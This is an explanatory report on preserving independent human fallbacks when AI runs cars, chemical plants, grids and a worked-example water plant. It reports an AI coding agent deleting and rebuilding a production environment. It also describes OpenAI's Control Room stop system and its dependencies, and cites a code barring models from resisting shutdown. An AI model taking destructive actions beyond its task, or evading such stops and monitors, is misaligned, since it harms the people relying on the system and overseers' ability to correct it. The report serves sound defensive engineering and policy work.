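Passengers may be the first to notice trouble, such as smoke in the cabin or a person caught in a door. Sidley reports that NHTSA has taken no position on how a passenger should be able to stop the car or how the car should respond. For now, the agency will rely on its power to act against safety defects. A button that signals the software to pull over would do little harm if a child pressed it, but it would not work if the software failed. A switch that cut the motor and applied the brakes directly would still work, but it could leave the car on a railway crossing. One compromise is a button that signals the software first and stops the car directly only if the software does not respond within a few seconds.

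### A safe stop that blocks an ambulance

A stop that is safe for the passenger can endanger other people, as when Waymo's cars delayed emergency crews in the San Francisco blackout. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognize flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called the failure to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that they are rare "edge cases".

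The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described Waymo as the obvious target, since it was running driverless cars in 11 US cities. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear companies' solutions, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that companies had to solve the problem by then.

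The definition of a minimal risk condition is part of the problem, because it concerns the risk of a crash. A car stopped in front of a fire station may be very unlikely to hit anything while still blocking the fire engines. If the definition also counted the delay to other people, some stops would be unacceptable even when the car is in no danger, and the car would have to keep enough working equipment to move out of the way.

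Someone on the scene also needs a way to move a driverless car that won't move on its own. A police officer can put an ordinary car in neutral or drive it away. Zoox's exemption file includes an emergency response guide and training material for responders, but under the 2025 conditions it was the company's field staff who had the means to take control. The conditions required these staff to be available at all times but set no deadline for reaching the car.

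The same calculation that counts against a brake pedal for passengers favours a manual control for emergency responders, because far fewer people would have access to it, they would be trained, and the car could be limited to walking pace. The control would need a lock to keep out thieves, and responders would have to carry the key. It would also have to work without the driving software, since a software failure may be why the car is blocking the road.

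## How AI makes a fallback depend on the AI

Dependence on AI is harder to see in plants and power grids than in a robotaxi without pedals, because companies usually add AI to systems that people could already run and leave the old controls in place. A cooling-water valve may keep its handwheel for decades, but if workers need an AI to know when to turn it, they no longer have an independent way to run the valve.

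Most of the AI in these systems is machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data instead of rules a programmer wrote. Some systems use neural networks to forecast electricity demand or adjust valves. Newer ones use large language models, which process and produce text. Engineers call a language model an agent when it can also operate other software and carry out a task in several steps.

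### Five roles for AI

| Role | What the AI does for a cooling-water valve | What people may lack when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends a setting, which an operator enters | Another way to work out the right setting |
| Direct controller | Moves the valve | Practice, or conventional controls that can do the job |
| Monitor and alarm filter | Watches the readings and passes on those that seem important | Any sign that the valve needs attention |
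| Interface | Turns an operator's request into commands, and sensor readings into an answer | A way to send a command or check its effect |
| Author or maintainer | Writes the backup controller's program or the manual procedure | A fallback that is free of the AI's mistakes |

One product can fill several roles, but the difference between advice and direct control matters most. When a product has direct control, its mistakes take effect unless a person or another safeguard stops them, whereas mistaken advice has no effect until someone acts on it.

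### Advice that replaces the old method

Most of the AI that power companies have described publicly gives advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from AI that helps choose which power stations to run.

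Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to use a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree change in the forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts. Running short in extreme weather could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, which a better forecast might avoid.

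Santee Cooper's staff can still overrule the AI's forecast, but they need another forecast to judge when they should. A Google executive said that conventional weather models work well for 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy. The utility could therefore manage for a day or two without the AI if it keeps the staff and software that turn a conventional weather forecast into a demand forecast. Wilson described the change as a move away from "legacy, clunky, cumbersome processes". An older process like this may be the only fallback, but a company that wants to save money has little reason to maintain it.

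The advice is also hard to check afterwards. An expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out which information an AI had used, or how and why it had acted on it.

### From advice to direct control

Following advice takes work, which gives companies a reason to let the AI act directly. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a successor that changed the settings itself. It repeated these steps every five minutes:

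1. The AI, which ran in the cloud, collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The AI chose the actions that would use the least energy within its safety limits.
4. The data centre's local control system checked those actions against its own limits and carried them out.

Operators could switch off the AI at any time, and conventional on-site rules would then control the cooling. The AI reduced the energy used for cooling by 12% at first and about 30% after nine months. Without it, the data centre would use more energy but still cool its servers.

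That fallback works only as long as the old rules can keep the servers cool. If a company added so many servers that only the AI could keep them cool, they would overheat when the AI was switched off. There is no sign that Google did this, but no one could tell from the switch alone whether the old rules were still enough.

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, had a weaker fallback from the start. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column with two valves that conventional automation could not control well, so operators adjusted them by hand. The automation company Yokogawa trained an AI on a simulator using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At first, operators entered the AI's recommendations themselves. In early 2022, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials,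 had adopted the AI after almost a year of testing, and that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". The DCS, or distributed control system, is the plant's ordinary control computer. In normal operation, though, an experienced person adjusted the two valves that the AI now controls, and the staff say a person can't operate both at once, as the AI does. When ENEOS's head of production technology welcomed the AI, he mentioned that experienced staff were retiring. The fallback therefore relies on skills that the company already expected to lose. Separate safety equipment can prevent an accident but can't keep the plant producing.

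AI has since begun to control larger plants directly. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses chemicals called amines to remove corrosive gases from natural gas. In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, power use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually far less often. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. The company does not explain who or what takes over when the agents are off. Fewer interventions are good for efficiency, but they give operators less practice at running the process without the agents.

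There is less public evidence of AI directly controlling power grids. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) compares five grid agents, all tried by their developers on small or standard test networks. These agents used language models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be much more capable. Companies may also be using AI on live grids without having disclosed it. Santee Cooper plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes on their own but declined to say which processes. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered companies to list every use of AI because the extent of its use "remains unclear".

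The fallback also depends on how a supplier adds AI to grid control software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* distinguishes "hybrid" products, which connect to an outside AI application, from "native" ones, which have AI in their core functions. A utility can probably disconnect an outside application and keep using its control software, but it may not be able to turn off built-in AI separately. The laboratory based its ratings on suppliers' claims, which it has not tested.

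### Alarms and commands that pass through the AI

Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. An AI that filters alarms could make that mistake more likely, because it hides the unimportant ones and operators get used to periods without alarms.

An AI filter can also let the number of alarms grow beyond what people can handle, because a plant may install many sensors that it wouldn't have added without the filter. Suppose a plant produces 1,000 alarms a day, the AI passes on 50, and staff have time to check 200. If the filter fails, staff can check only one alarm in five.

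*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that a monitoring system should be judged by how long it takes to contain a problem after it starts, including the time people need to understand an alert and get approval to act. A fast detector can fail this test if nobody understands its alerts. An article in Utility Dive warns that when AI monitors utilities' networks, companies may be unable to explain its findings to auditors. Staff who cannot explain why the AI dismissed an alarm would also struggle to do its job when it fails.

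Engineers may also come to monitor and operate the grid through language models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn a grid company's requests into simulations and summarize the results. These are planning studies, so engineers have time to check a strange result. In live control, the same arrangement would route both the order to open a breaker and the confirmation that it opened through one model. A network failure at the Hatch nuclear plant disrupted both controls and displays, but frozen screens at least give operators a clue that something is wrong. A language model could generate a fluent but false report that a closed breaker is open. Typing an override into the same interface would not help, because the model would have to interpret that too.

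### When AI writes or maintains the fallback

Switching off an AI does not remove the programs and instructions it has already written. If a model wrote the programs for both the main controller and the backup, both may contain the same mistake, as the experiments by Ron and Nogueira and their colleagues suggest. Two suppliers could create this problem without knowing it if their programmers used the same model. An error in an AI-written emergency procedure could also mislead a crew working entirely by hand.

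Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant reads manuals, maintenance records and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator accepts it. Other software then reuses the false information, which slows recovery. A crew that turned off the assistant and consulted the altered document could make the same mistake.

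In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt the environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) cites press reports of an outage of more than 13 hours and describes it as a major regional failure. Amazon disputed such reports, blaming misconfigured access permissions and saying the outage affected only that tool in one region. On either account, an agent with permission to maintain a system also had permission to delete it. If such an agent can also alter the backups, one mistake can disable both the system and the means of restoring it.

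### How AI differs from older software

Older software can also act too fast for people to follow, run in a distant data centre or fail at many sites at once. AI makes some of these problems worse and adds others.

**Changing behaviour.** Conventional software behaves the same way until someone changes it, even if its surroundings change. An AI's performance can decline when conditions differ from its training data, and its behaviour may change when the company retrains it or the supplier updates it. The ENEOS model did keep working through temperature swings of about 40°C and modifications to the plant. But Chin and colleagues cite a complaint from an AI director at the chipmaker AMD that Anthropic's Claude made 80 times as many requests and produced worse results after a February 2026 update. This is one customer's account of a coding tool, but if a supplier could update a plant's AI in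 the same way, last month's fallback drill might have tested a version that is no longer in use.

An AI's reasons for its actions can be hard to inspect. During the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, nervous operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The moves worked, and the operators became comfortable with them. However, operators who have learned that strange moves are usually right have less reason to intervene when one is wrong.

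**Speed.** Thapa and colleagues warn that AI can act faster than people can check or approve its actions. Whether it does depends on the design. Google's cooling system changed settings every five minutes, which gave operators some time to react, but an agent with access to many breakers could open them all within seconds.

A company that relies on a cloud-hosted AI loses access to it when the connection fails, possibly during the same storm or cyberattack that makes the AI's help most valuable. Google kept rules on site partly for this reason. A company that removes its local controller to save money has no such protection.

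### One model at many sites

When many sites use the same model, one defect or bad update can affect them all. Suppose 50 plants use AI controllers, and each controller has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one plant loses its controller every two days, whether the failures are independent or shared. The chance of a very bad day is completely different:

| Cause of the failures | Chance that at least ten plants fail on the same day |
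|---|---|
| All independent | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| One in ten comes from the shared model | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All come from the shared model | 1 in 100 |

In the middle row, all 50 plants would fail together about once every three years. The numbers are invented, but they show why a good record at single sites can be misleading. A company might keep one expert team that can travel to any plant whose AI fails. That team would be enough on almost every day, but it couldn't cover every plant if they all failed at once. If hospitals, water companies and power companies all used the same model, they might also be unable to help one another when it failed.

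The CrowdStrike update in 2024 caused a shared failure, but it involved conventional security software. Evidence about AI is much weaker. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources and found 23 relevant to failures that spread between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack or defend systems. They call the evidence on such failures sparse. The number of papers does not measure how often these failures happen, and few companies have relied on a common AI model long enough to provide a record.

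### A stop nobody can afford to use

Managers may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI but no acceptable way to continue the service without it. The disruption would then put strong pressure on them to leave it running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this as one reason that an off switch may not be enough. Chin and colleagues add that a company may be reluctant to give up an AI that was very expensive to install, even if the company's goals have changed.

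A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone giving up authority. Suppose operators think there is a probability *p* that the AI has a serious fault. If it does, leaving it on will cause a loss *L*. Switching it off prevents that loss but costs *S*, whether or not there was a fault. Stopping is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *S*

The operators' suspicion therefore has to exceed *S*/*L*. In the table, a faulty AI would cause a $10 million loss, and only the quality of the fallback varies.

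| State of the fallback | Cost of stopping | Suspicion needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff can take over within the hour | $100,000 | 1% |
| Staff need a day to reorganize | $2 million | 20% |
| Few people remember how to do the work | $8 million | 80% |
| Nobody can continue the service | $15 million | Stopping is never worthwhile |

These figures are also invented. Evidence of a fault often starts weak and grows, so a higher threshold means a later stop. In the last row, managers would leave the AI on even if they were certain it was faulty. The model overstates the benefit of stopping because it assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people and other software may already have acted on the AI's output, and switching the AI off doesn't reverse those actions.

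The claim that organizations will become unable to stop their AI comes from analysis, not from incidents. Sienicki and Sienicki's study is conceptual and concerns how AI could lead to human extinction, although the problem they describe could occur at a single water company. Thapa and colleagues base their warning about a gap between nominal and effective control on a literature review. Chin and colleagues cite real incidents elsewhere in their paper, but none in which a company wanted to stop an AI and could not.

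Real shutdowns support one part of the argument, that stopping a system can be very disruptive. When Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco blackout, its passengers had other ways to travel. Suspending it would be harder in a city that no longer had buses and taxis. The UK's flight-plan failure was very expensive. In that case, conventional software disconnected itself, but managers who suspected a subtle fault in such a system would need strong evidence before choosing to cause that much disruption.

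Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider this outcome inevitable. Independent fallbacks, people who still know the work, and tested ways to hand over control all make stopping less disruptive.

### How AI can strengthen a fallback

AI can also help people maintain and use their fallbacks. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers. The same approach could identify a worn breaker before a crew has to close it by hand. Thapa and colleagues list operator training as a potential benefit of AI. Staff at Yokkaichi say they learn new techniques by watching the AI adjust the valves. Plants that build a simulator to train an AI could also use it to train people.

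Researchers are also testing AI for recovery. One of the five grid agents, GAIA, covers black start, the process of restarting a grid after a complete blackout. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses overloads and voltage problems in a simulated network. It tries a remedy, such as reducing a generator's output, then recalculates the power flows and tries again if problems remain. Such a tool could help a few engineers choose a safe order for reconnecting lines. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI to support grid operators in real time.

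AI help is safer when it comes before an emergency, because its results last after the AI stops. A repaired breaker still works, and a trained operator keeps the skill for some time. Help during an emergency requires the AI, its power supply and its data to survive whatever caused the emergency. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews restored power with their control computers wrecked and their telephones disrupted. An AI in the cloud would have been little use to them, but one on a battery-powered laptop with a recent diagram of the grid might have helped.

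## Keeping ways to intervene that do not depend on the AI

A company can train an AI to stop when told to, or it can build a plant that runs or stops safely without the AI. An AI trained to accept shutdown may behave differently after an update or in a situation the training did not cover. Whether the plant can operate or shut down without the AI depends on how it is built, which an inspector can check by tracing the wiring.

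### Accepting shutdown and being removable

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets rules for how the company's own models behave. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that it bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft published the 37-page draft in September 2026 to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

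Suppose such a model controls a pump. If the training works, the model will stop when an operator tells it to. But the order has to reach the model, and something else has to control the pump afterwards.

A switch that disconnects the wire between the AI and the pump works whether or not the AI cooperates. The operator can use it without knowing how the developer trained the model or what the last update changed. The switch is enough only if the AI has no other access to the pump. If the AI also has a maintenance account on the pump's controller, someone has to close that account too.

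OpenAI's system for stopping its research models falls between these two approaches. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The model does not have to cooperate, but the stop still runs through software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

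1. A monitoring system, which uses a model to check another model's reasoning and actions, sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

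This stop depends on the monitor detecting a problem and identifying the right job, and on every copy of the model running on software that makes the check. It depends less on Control Room itself, because if Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the service returns. That is a sensible default for research, because an experiment can wait. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs but not its customer services, which have their own means of stopping a model.

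A power grid or water plant would need a different default, because refusing every request could leave a pump without instructions. The acceptable delay also depends on the process. An AI that adds chlorine to water can do little harm in 35 seconds, but one with access to many breakers could black out a city in that time.

### A water plant with a removable AI

A hypothetical plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour and uses AI to decide how much chlorine to add. Its numbers are invented, except for the legal limits.

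Chlorine kills germs, but it also reacts with organic matter in the water, which uses some of it up. The amount left over is the residual:

residual = dose − chlorine used up

US rules allow the residual in water entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for no more than four hours, and they cap the yearly average at 4 mg/L. On an ordinary day, the river water uses up 1.2 mg/L, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves 0.8 mg/L.

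The water spends 40 minutes in a tank while the chlorine works, and an analyser at the far end measures how much chlorine is left. A controller that reacts only to this reading is always 40 minutes late. The AI uses the water's temperature, its cloudiness and recent rain to predict how much chlorine the water will use up, and requests a new dose every five minutes. The treated water then flows into a reservoir that holds four hours' supply.

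The plant has five parts that let people or simpler equipment take over:

| Part | What it does | What keeps it independent of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing controller | Runs the chlorine pump. It follows the AI's request or, if there is none, adds a fixed 3.5 mg/L | The AI has no account on it |
| Limit controller | Keeps the dose between 1.5 and 4.0 mg/L, whatever the dosing controller orders | It has its own flow meter, and changing its limits requires a key and a visit |
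| Second analyser | Measures the residual. Outside 0.4 to 2.5 mg/L, it disconnects the AI, diverts the water away from the reservoir and phones a worker | It has its own sampling pipe, display, wiring and phone line |
| Local switch | Has three positions: AI, conventional and hand | "Conventional" opens the wire that carries the AI's request, and "hand" also cuts power to the pump |
| Hand valve | Lets chlorine solution run down from its tank into the water, past a simple flow gauge | It needs no electricity |

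The limit controller and second analyser resemble a safety instrumented system, except that they divert the plant's water only if they cannot keep the plant running.

The AI's request arrives as an electric current on a single pair of wires, a method many industrial instruments use. A current of 4 milliamps means a dose of 1.5 mg/L, and 20 milliamps means 4.0 mg/L. The wires can carry only this one number, so an intruder who takes over the AI's server cannot use them to reprogram the plant. If the current drops to zero, the dosing controller switches to its fixed dose.

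An operator dosing chlorine by hand needs to know how far to open the valve. A dose of 2.0 mg/L in a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour takes 2 kg of chlorine an hour, or 16 litres of a solution containing 125 grams per litre. A printed card beside the valve lists the settings for other flows. The operator then checks the residual chlorine with a portable test kit.

### Four failures traced through the plant

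A failure in a control loop can start in the controller, its model of the process, a sensor, an actuator or the delays between them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses this breakdown to look for ways people could lose control of systems containing AI. It analyses a simple loop and leaves out systems in which people and AI share control, so an analysis of the water plant must also cover what its workers have to do.

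The AI runs in a distant data centre and can lose its connection to the plant. A small converter at the plant turns the AI's messages into the current on the wires. If the converter held the last value after the connection failed, the pump would keep adding the old dose even if the water changed. The converter therefore has to cut the current when it has received no new message for, say, ten minutes. The dosing controller then adds 3.5 mg/L, and the residual rises to 2.3 mg/L. That is safe, but customers may complain about the taste until staff test the water and lower the dose. A faulty converter could still keep sending an old request, in which case the second analyser would have to detect the problem.

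A storm washes leaves and soil into the river, and the water starts using up 2.5 mg/L. The AI's model is wrong for these conditions because its training data included no storm like this, so the AI keeps requesting 2.0 mg/L. The limit controller does nothing because that is a permitted dose.

| Minutes after the storm water arrives | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI keeps the dose at 2.0 mg/L, which the water uses up completely |
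| 40 | The second analyser finds no chlorine, disconnects the AI and diverts the water; the dose rises to 3.5 |
| 80 | The first correctly treated water reaches the end of the tank with a residual of 1.0, and the reservoir starts filling again |

The plant discards about 670 cubic metres, and the reservoir supplies the town in the meantime. Without the diversion, the water would have flowed into the reservoir before anyone could correct the dose. Raising the lower limit from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L would have prevented this failure, but on an ordinary day the plant would then use at least 50% more chlorine than it needs.

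Suppose the AI's own analyser starts reading 0.6 mg/L too high. The AI tries to bring the reading back to 0.8 by lowering the dose to 1.4, but cannot go below 1.5. The true residual falls to 0.3, and the second analyser disconnects the AI. The conventional mode uses a fixed dose because adjusting it according to the faulty analyser would repeat the AI's mistake.

The plant has no automatic protection if a technician calibrates both analysers with the same bad reference sample. Both would then read too high, and only someone with a portable test kit and a separate supply of chemicals would find the error.

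In late 2023, Iranian state-sponsored hackers locked operators out of internet-connected controllers at US municipal water facilities. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that the affected authorities took systems offline and switched to manual operation. The controllers were conventional, so removing an AI would not have helped.

Suppose an intruder takes over the example plant's dosing controller at night, orders the maximum dose and makes the control-room screens show normal readings. The limit controller holds the dose at 4.0 mg/L, which leaves a residual of 2.8 mg/L. The second analyser disconnects the AI, but this doesn't help because the intruder, not the AI, is ordering the dose. Switching to the conventional mode doesn't help either, because it runs on the same compromised controller. Diverting the water protects the town, and a worker has up to four hours to drive to the plant,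 turn the switch to "hand" and open the valve.

An intruder might also reach the limit controller, as the TRITON attackers reached safety controllers in Saudi Arabia. The pump's size would then set the maximum dose. A pump that delivers 36 litres an hour can add at most 4.5 mg/L at full flow, but up to 9 mg/L if the flow halves at night.

All the dosing methods still draw from one chlorine tank, so an empty tank or a delivery of the wrong chemical would disable them all. The hand valve bypasses the limit controller, which is useful when a limit is wrong but also lets a tired worker add ten times the right dose. A mechanical stop on the valve would reduce that risk. The design covers only chlorine. If the AI also controlled the filters, pumps and other chemicals, the worker who arrived at night might have to run all of them at once.

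### What the security agencies recommend

Nine government agencies from seven countries recommend many of these features in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its partners include the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The guidance is for companies that run critical infrastructure and covers four matters that bear on manual fallbacks:

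- **Going back:** Any process that uses AI should have a mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation.
- **Deciding when:** Companies should set thresholds for leaving the AI, for example when its performance or safety falls below a certain level.
- **Moving data:** The plant should push data out to the AI, preferably over a one-way link, so that the AI does not become a permanent route into the plant.
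- **Planning:** Safety procedures and plans for cyber incidents should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

CISA and its partners also want companies to list every AI component and everything that relies on one. They advise buyers to ask suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection, and to negotiate the right to turn off its AI features. The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills, and suggest training them to check an AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

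One-way data flow is easy to arrange for an AI that only gives advice, but it conflicts with direct control because the AI's commands have to get back into the plant. The guidance recommends that companies limit direct control by AI without a person involved. At the water plant, an operator could read the AI's recommendation and type in the dose, which would keep the link strictly one-way. But nobody would do this every five minutes, so the plant would lose some of the AI's speed. The pair of wires is a compromise that lets in only one number, within fixed limits.

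The guidance is less specific about direct control than about advice. Both of its worked examples concern an AI that recommends maintenance. It sets no time limit for switching away from the AI and no practice schedule, and it does not require the fallback to be independent of the equipment that failed. A company could follow it by installing a "manual" button that sends commands to the same controller the AI uses. The guidance is also voluntary.

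Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a broader argument for acting early in *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle with. They want companies and governments to start managing AI's risks now, using established practices for new technology, before changes become too difficult and expensive.

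The forecast about workers may prove wrong, but acting early still makes sense at the water plant. An engineer can add the switch and a second analyser during installation for little more than the price of the parts. Ten years later, the town may have grown, the water may be too dirty for a fixed dose to treat, and the operators who knew the hand valve may have left.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If the water plant supplies the data centre that hosts its AI, a long water outage could disable the AI just when operators are trying to restore the supply.

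### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 requires a way to stop the AI, but the control need not be independent, so a stop button on the AI supplier's own screen could satisfy it. The article does not cover how to run the plant afterwards. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust.

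The law may not cover the water plant's AI. The high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people's health, which describes the chlorine controller well. But according to an explanatory passage in the Act, safety components in critical infrastructure protect people or equipment and are not necessary for the system to function. The plant's owner could argue that an AI that sets the dose is part of normal operation and therefore not a safety component.

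These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses on that list.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly restricts the state's power to limit how people use computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. An early version of the bill would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and some accounts of the law still describe such a duty. The enacted text requires companies only to write a reasonable risk management policy, taking account of a recognized framework such as NIST's. They can do this after deploying the AI, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

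| | Legally binding? | Requires a control? | Requires an independent control? | Requires a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | No | Recommends one | No | Recommends one |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, over the AI | No | No |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The US nuclear rules on diverse manual controls are much stricter, since they normally require both the controls and the displays to be independent of the safety computer. That standard would be excessive if applied to every AI product, but it would suit a water plant's chlorine supply. Adding a short requirement to any of the three texts would help a lot. The company would have to show that it can run the process, or stop it safely, with the AI disconnected.

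### Tests an inspector could run

An inspector could verify such a requirement in about a day. At the water plant, the inspection might include these tests:

1. **Disconnect the AI without warning.** The inspector turns the switch to "conventional" and times how long the plant takes to settle at a safe residual.
2. **Freeze the AI's request.** Someone blocks new messages while leaving the converter on. The converter should cut the current within ten minutes.
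3. **Request a dangerous dose.** With the pump emptying into a container instead of the water supply, a technician orders 10 mg/L. The limit controller should hold the dose at 4.0.
4. **Give the second analyser a bad sample.** The inspector feeds it water with no chlorine. It should disconnect the AI, divert the plant's water and reach a worker by phone.
5. **Run the plant by hand.** With the control-room screens off, one worker uses the valve, the printed card and the test kit to keep the residual within limits.

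The test of manual operation should last longer than four hours, because a plant could pass a shorter one by supplying stored water. It should also involve whoever is on shift, since a plant that passes only with its most experienced operator present does not have a dependable fallback. The inspector can leave the AI running with its wire disconnected, so that staff can compare its requests with their own decisions and reconnect it if they get into trouble.

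A few successful drills are weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a plant would have to pass 59 drills in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. Regulators could learn faster by combining results from similar plants, but the average might hide a few bad ones. A failed drill is more informative because it reveals a specific problem that staff can correct.

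### How often to practise

Drills also limit how long a hidden fault can last. Suppose the fallback develops such faults at a rate of *λ* a year, for example when a valve seizes or someone borrows the test kit. If a drill every *T* years finds every fault and staff fix it at once, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 years on average. When *λT* is small, the chance that the fallback is broken at any moment is about *λT*/2.

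If each drill costs *c*, the plant needs its fallback *f* times a year, and a broken fallback causes a loss *L*, the yearly cost is:

cost = *c*/*T* + *f* × *L* × *λT*/2

The table uses invented figures. A drill costs $2,000, and a failure to take over costs $5 million. Hidden faults develop once every five years on average, and the plant needs the fallback just as often.

| Time between drills | Chance that the fallback is broken | Cost of drills per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
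|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | $104,000 | $2,000 | $106,000 |
| One month | 0.8% | $24,000 | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Three months | 2.5% | $8,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| One year | 10% | $2,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 |

The total cost is lowest with a drill about every seven weeks, but any interval between one and three months costs nearly the same. Annual drills are almost as wasteful as weekly ones. If each drill cost $20,000, the best interval would be about five months. The calculation leaves out accidents that the drills might cause, which is a reason to hold drills in calm weather with a full reservoir.

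### What the fallback costs

Lost efficiency is often the smallest drawback of running a plant without its AI. A day without the AI at the water plant uses an extra 1.5 mg/L of chlorine, or 36 kg in 24,000 cubic metres, which costs $144 at $4 per kilogram. The loss is larger where the AI saves more. At the chemical plant in Yokkaichi, the AI used 40% less steam than manual control, so a day without it would take about two thirds more steam. One such day each month would raise annual steam use by about 2%, and the plant would keep most of the savings.

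A company also has to buy and maintain backup equipment, which can itself develop faults. The second analyser will sometimes give a false reading and disconnect an AI that was working well. During a storm, disconnecting the AI could replace a good prediction with a crude fixed dose. Setting the threshold further from the normal residual reduces false alarms but delays the response to real problems. The company should choose the threshold from the plant's own records, and it should investigate every disconnection so that staff do not learn to ignore them.

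Staff are probably the largest expense, because someone who can run the plant by hand must be available day and night. A single company may not be able to secure enough trained operators by paying more. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is close, training and career paths could collapse and leave too few people for essential work. Neighbouring water companies could share a reserve of trained operators, but the reserve would be too small if one faulty AI model disabled all their plants on the same day.

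Companies should count these costs when deciding whether to install an AI. Guidance that the US National Security Agency helped write with CISA advises companies to adopt AI in OT only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). If an AI saves $50,000 a year but a proper fallback costs $80,000 a year, the company is better off with conventional control. Without the fallback, the AI would look profitable only because customers would bear the risk.

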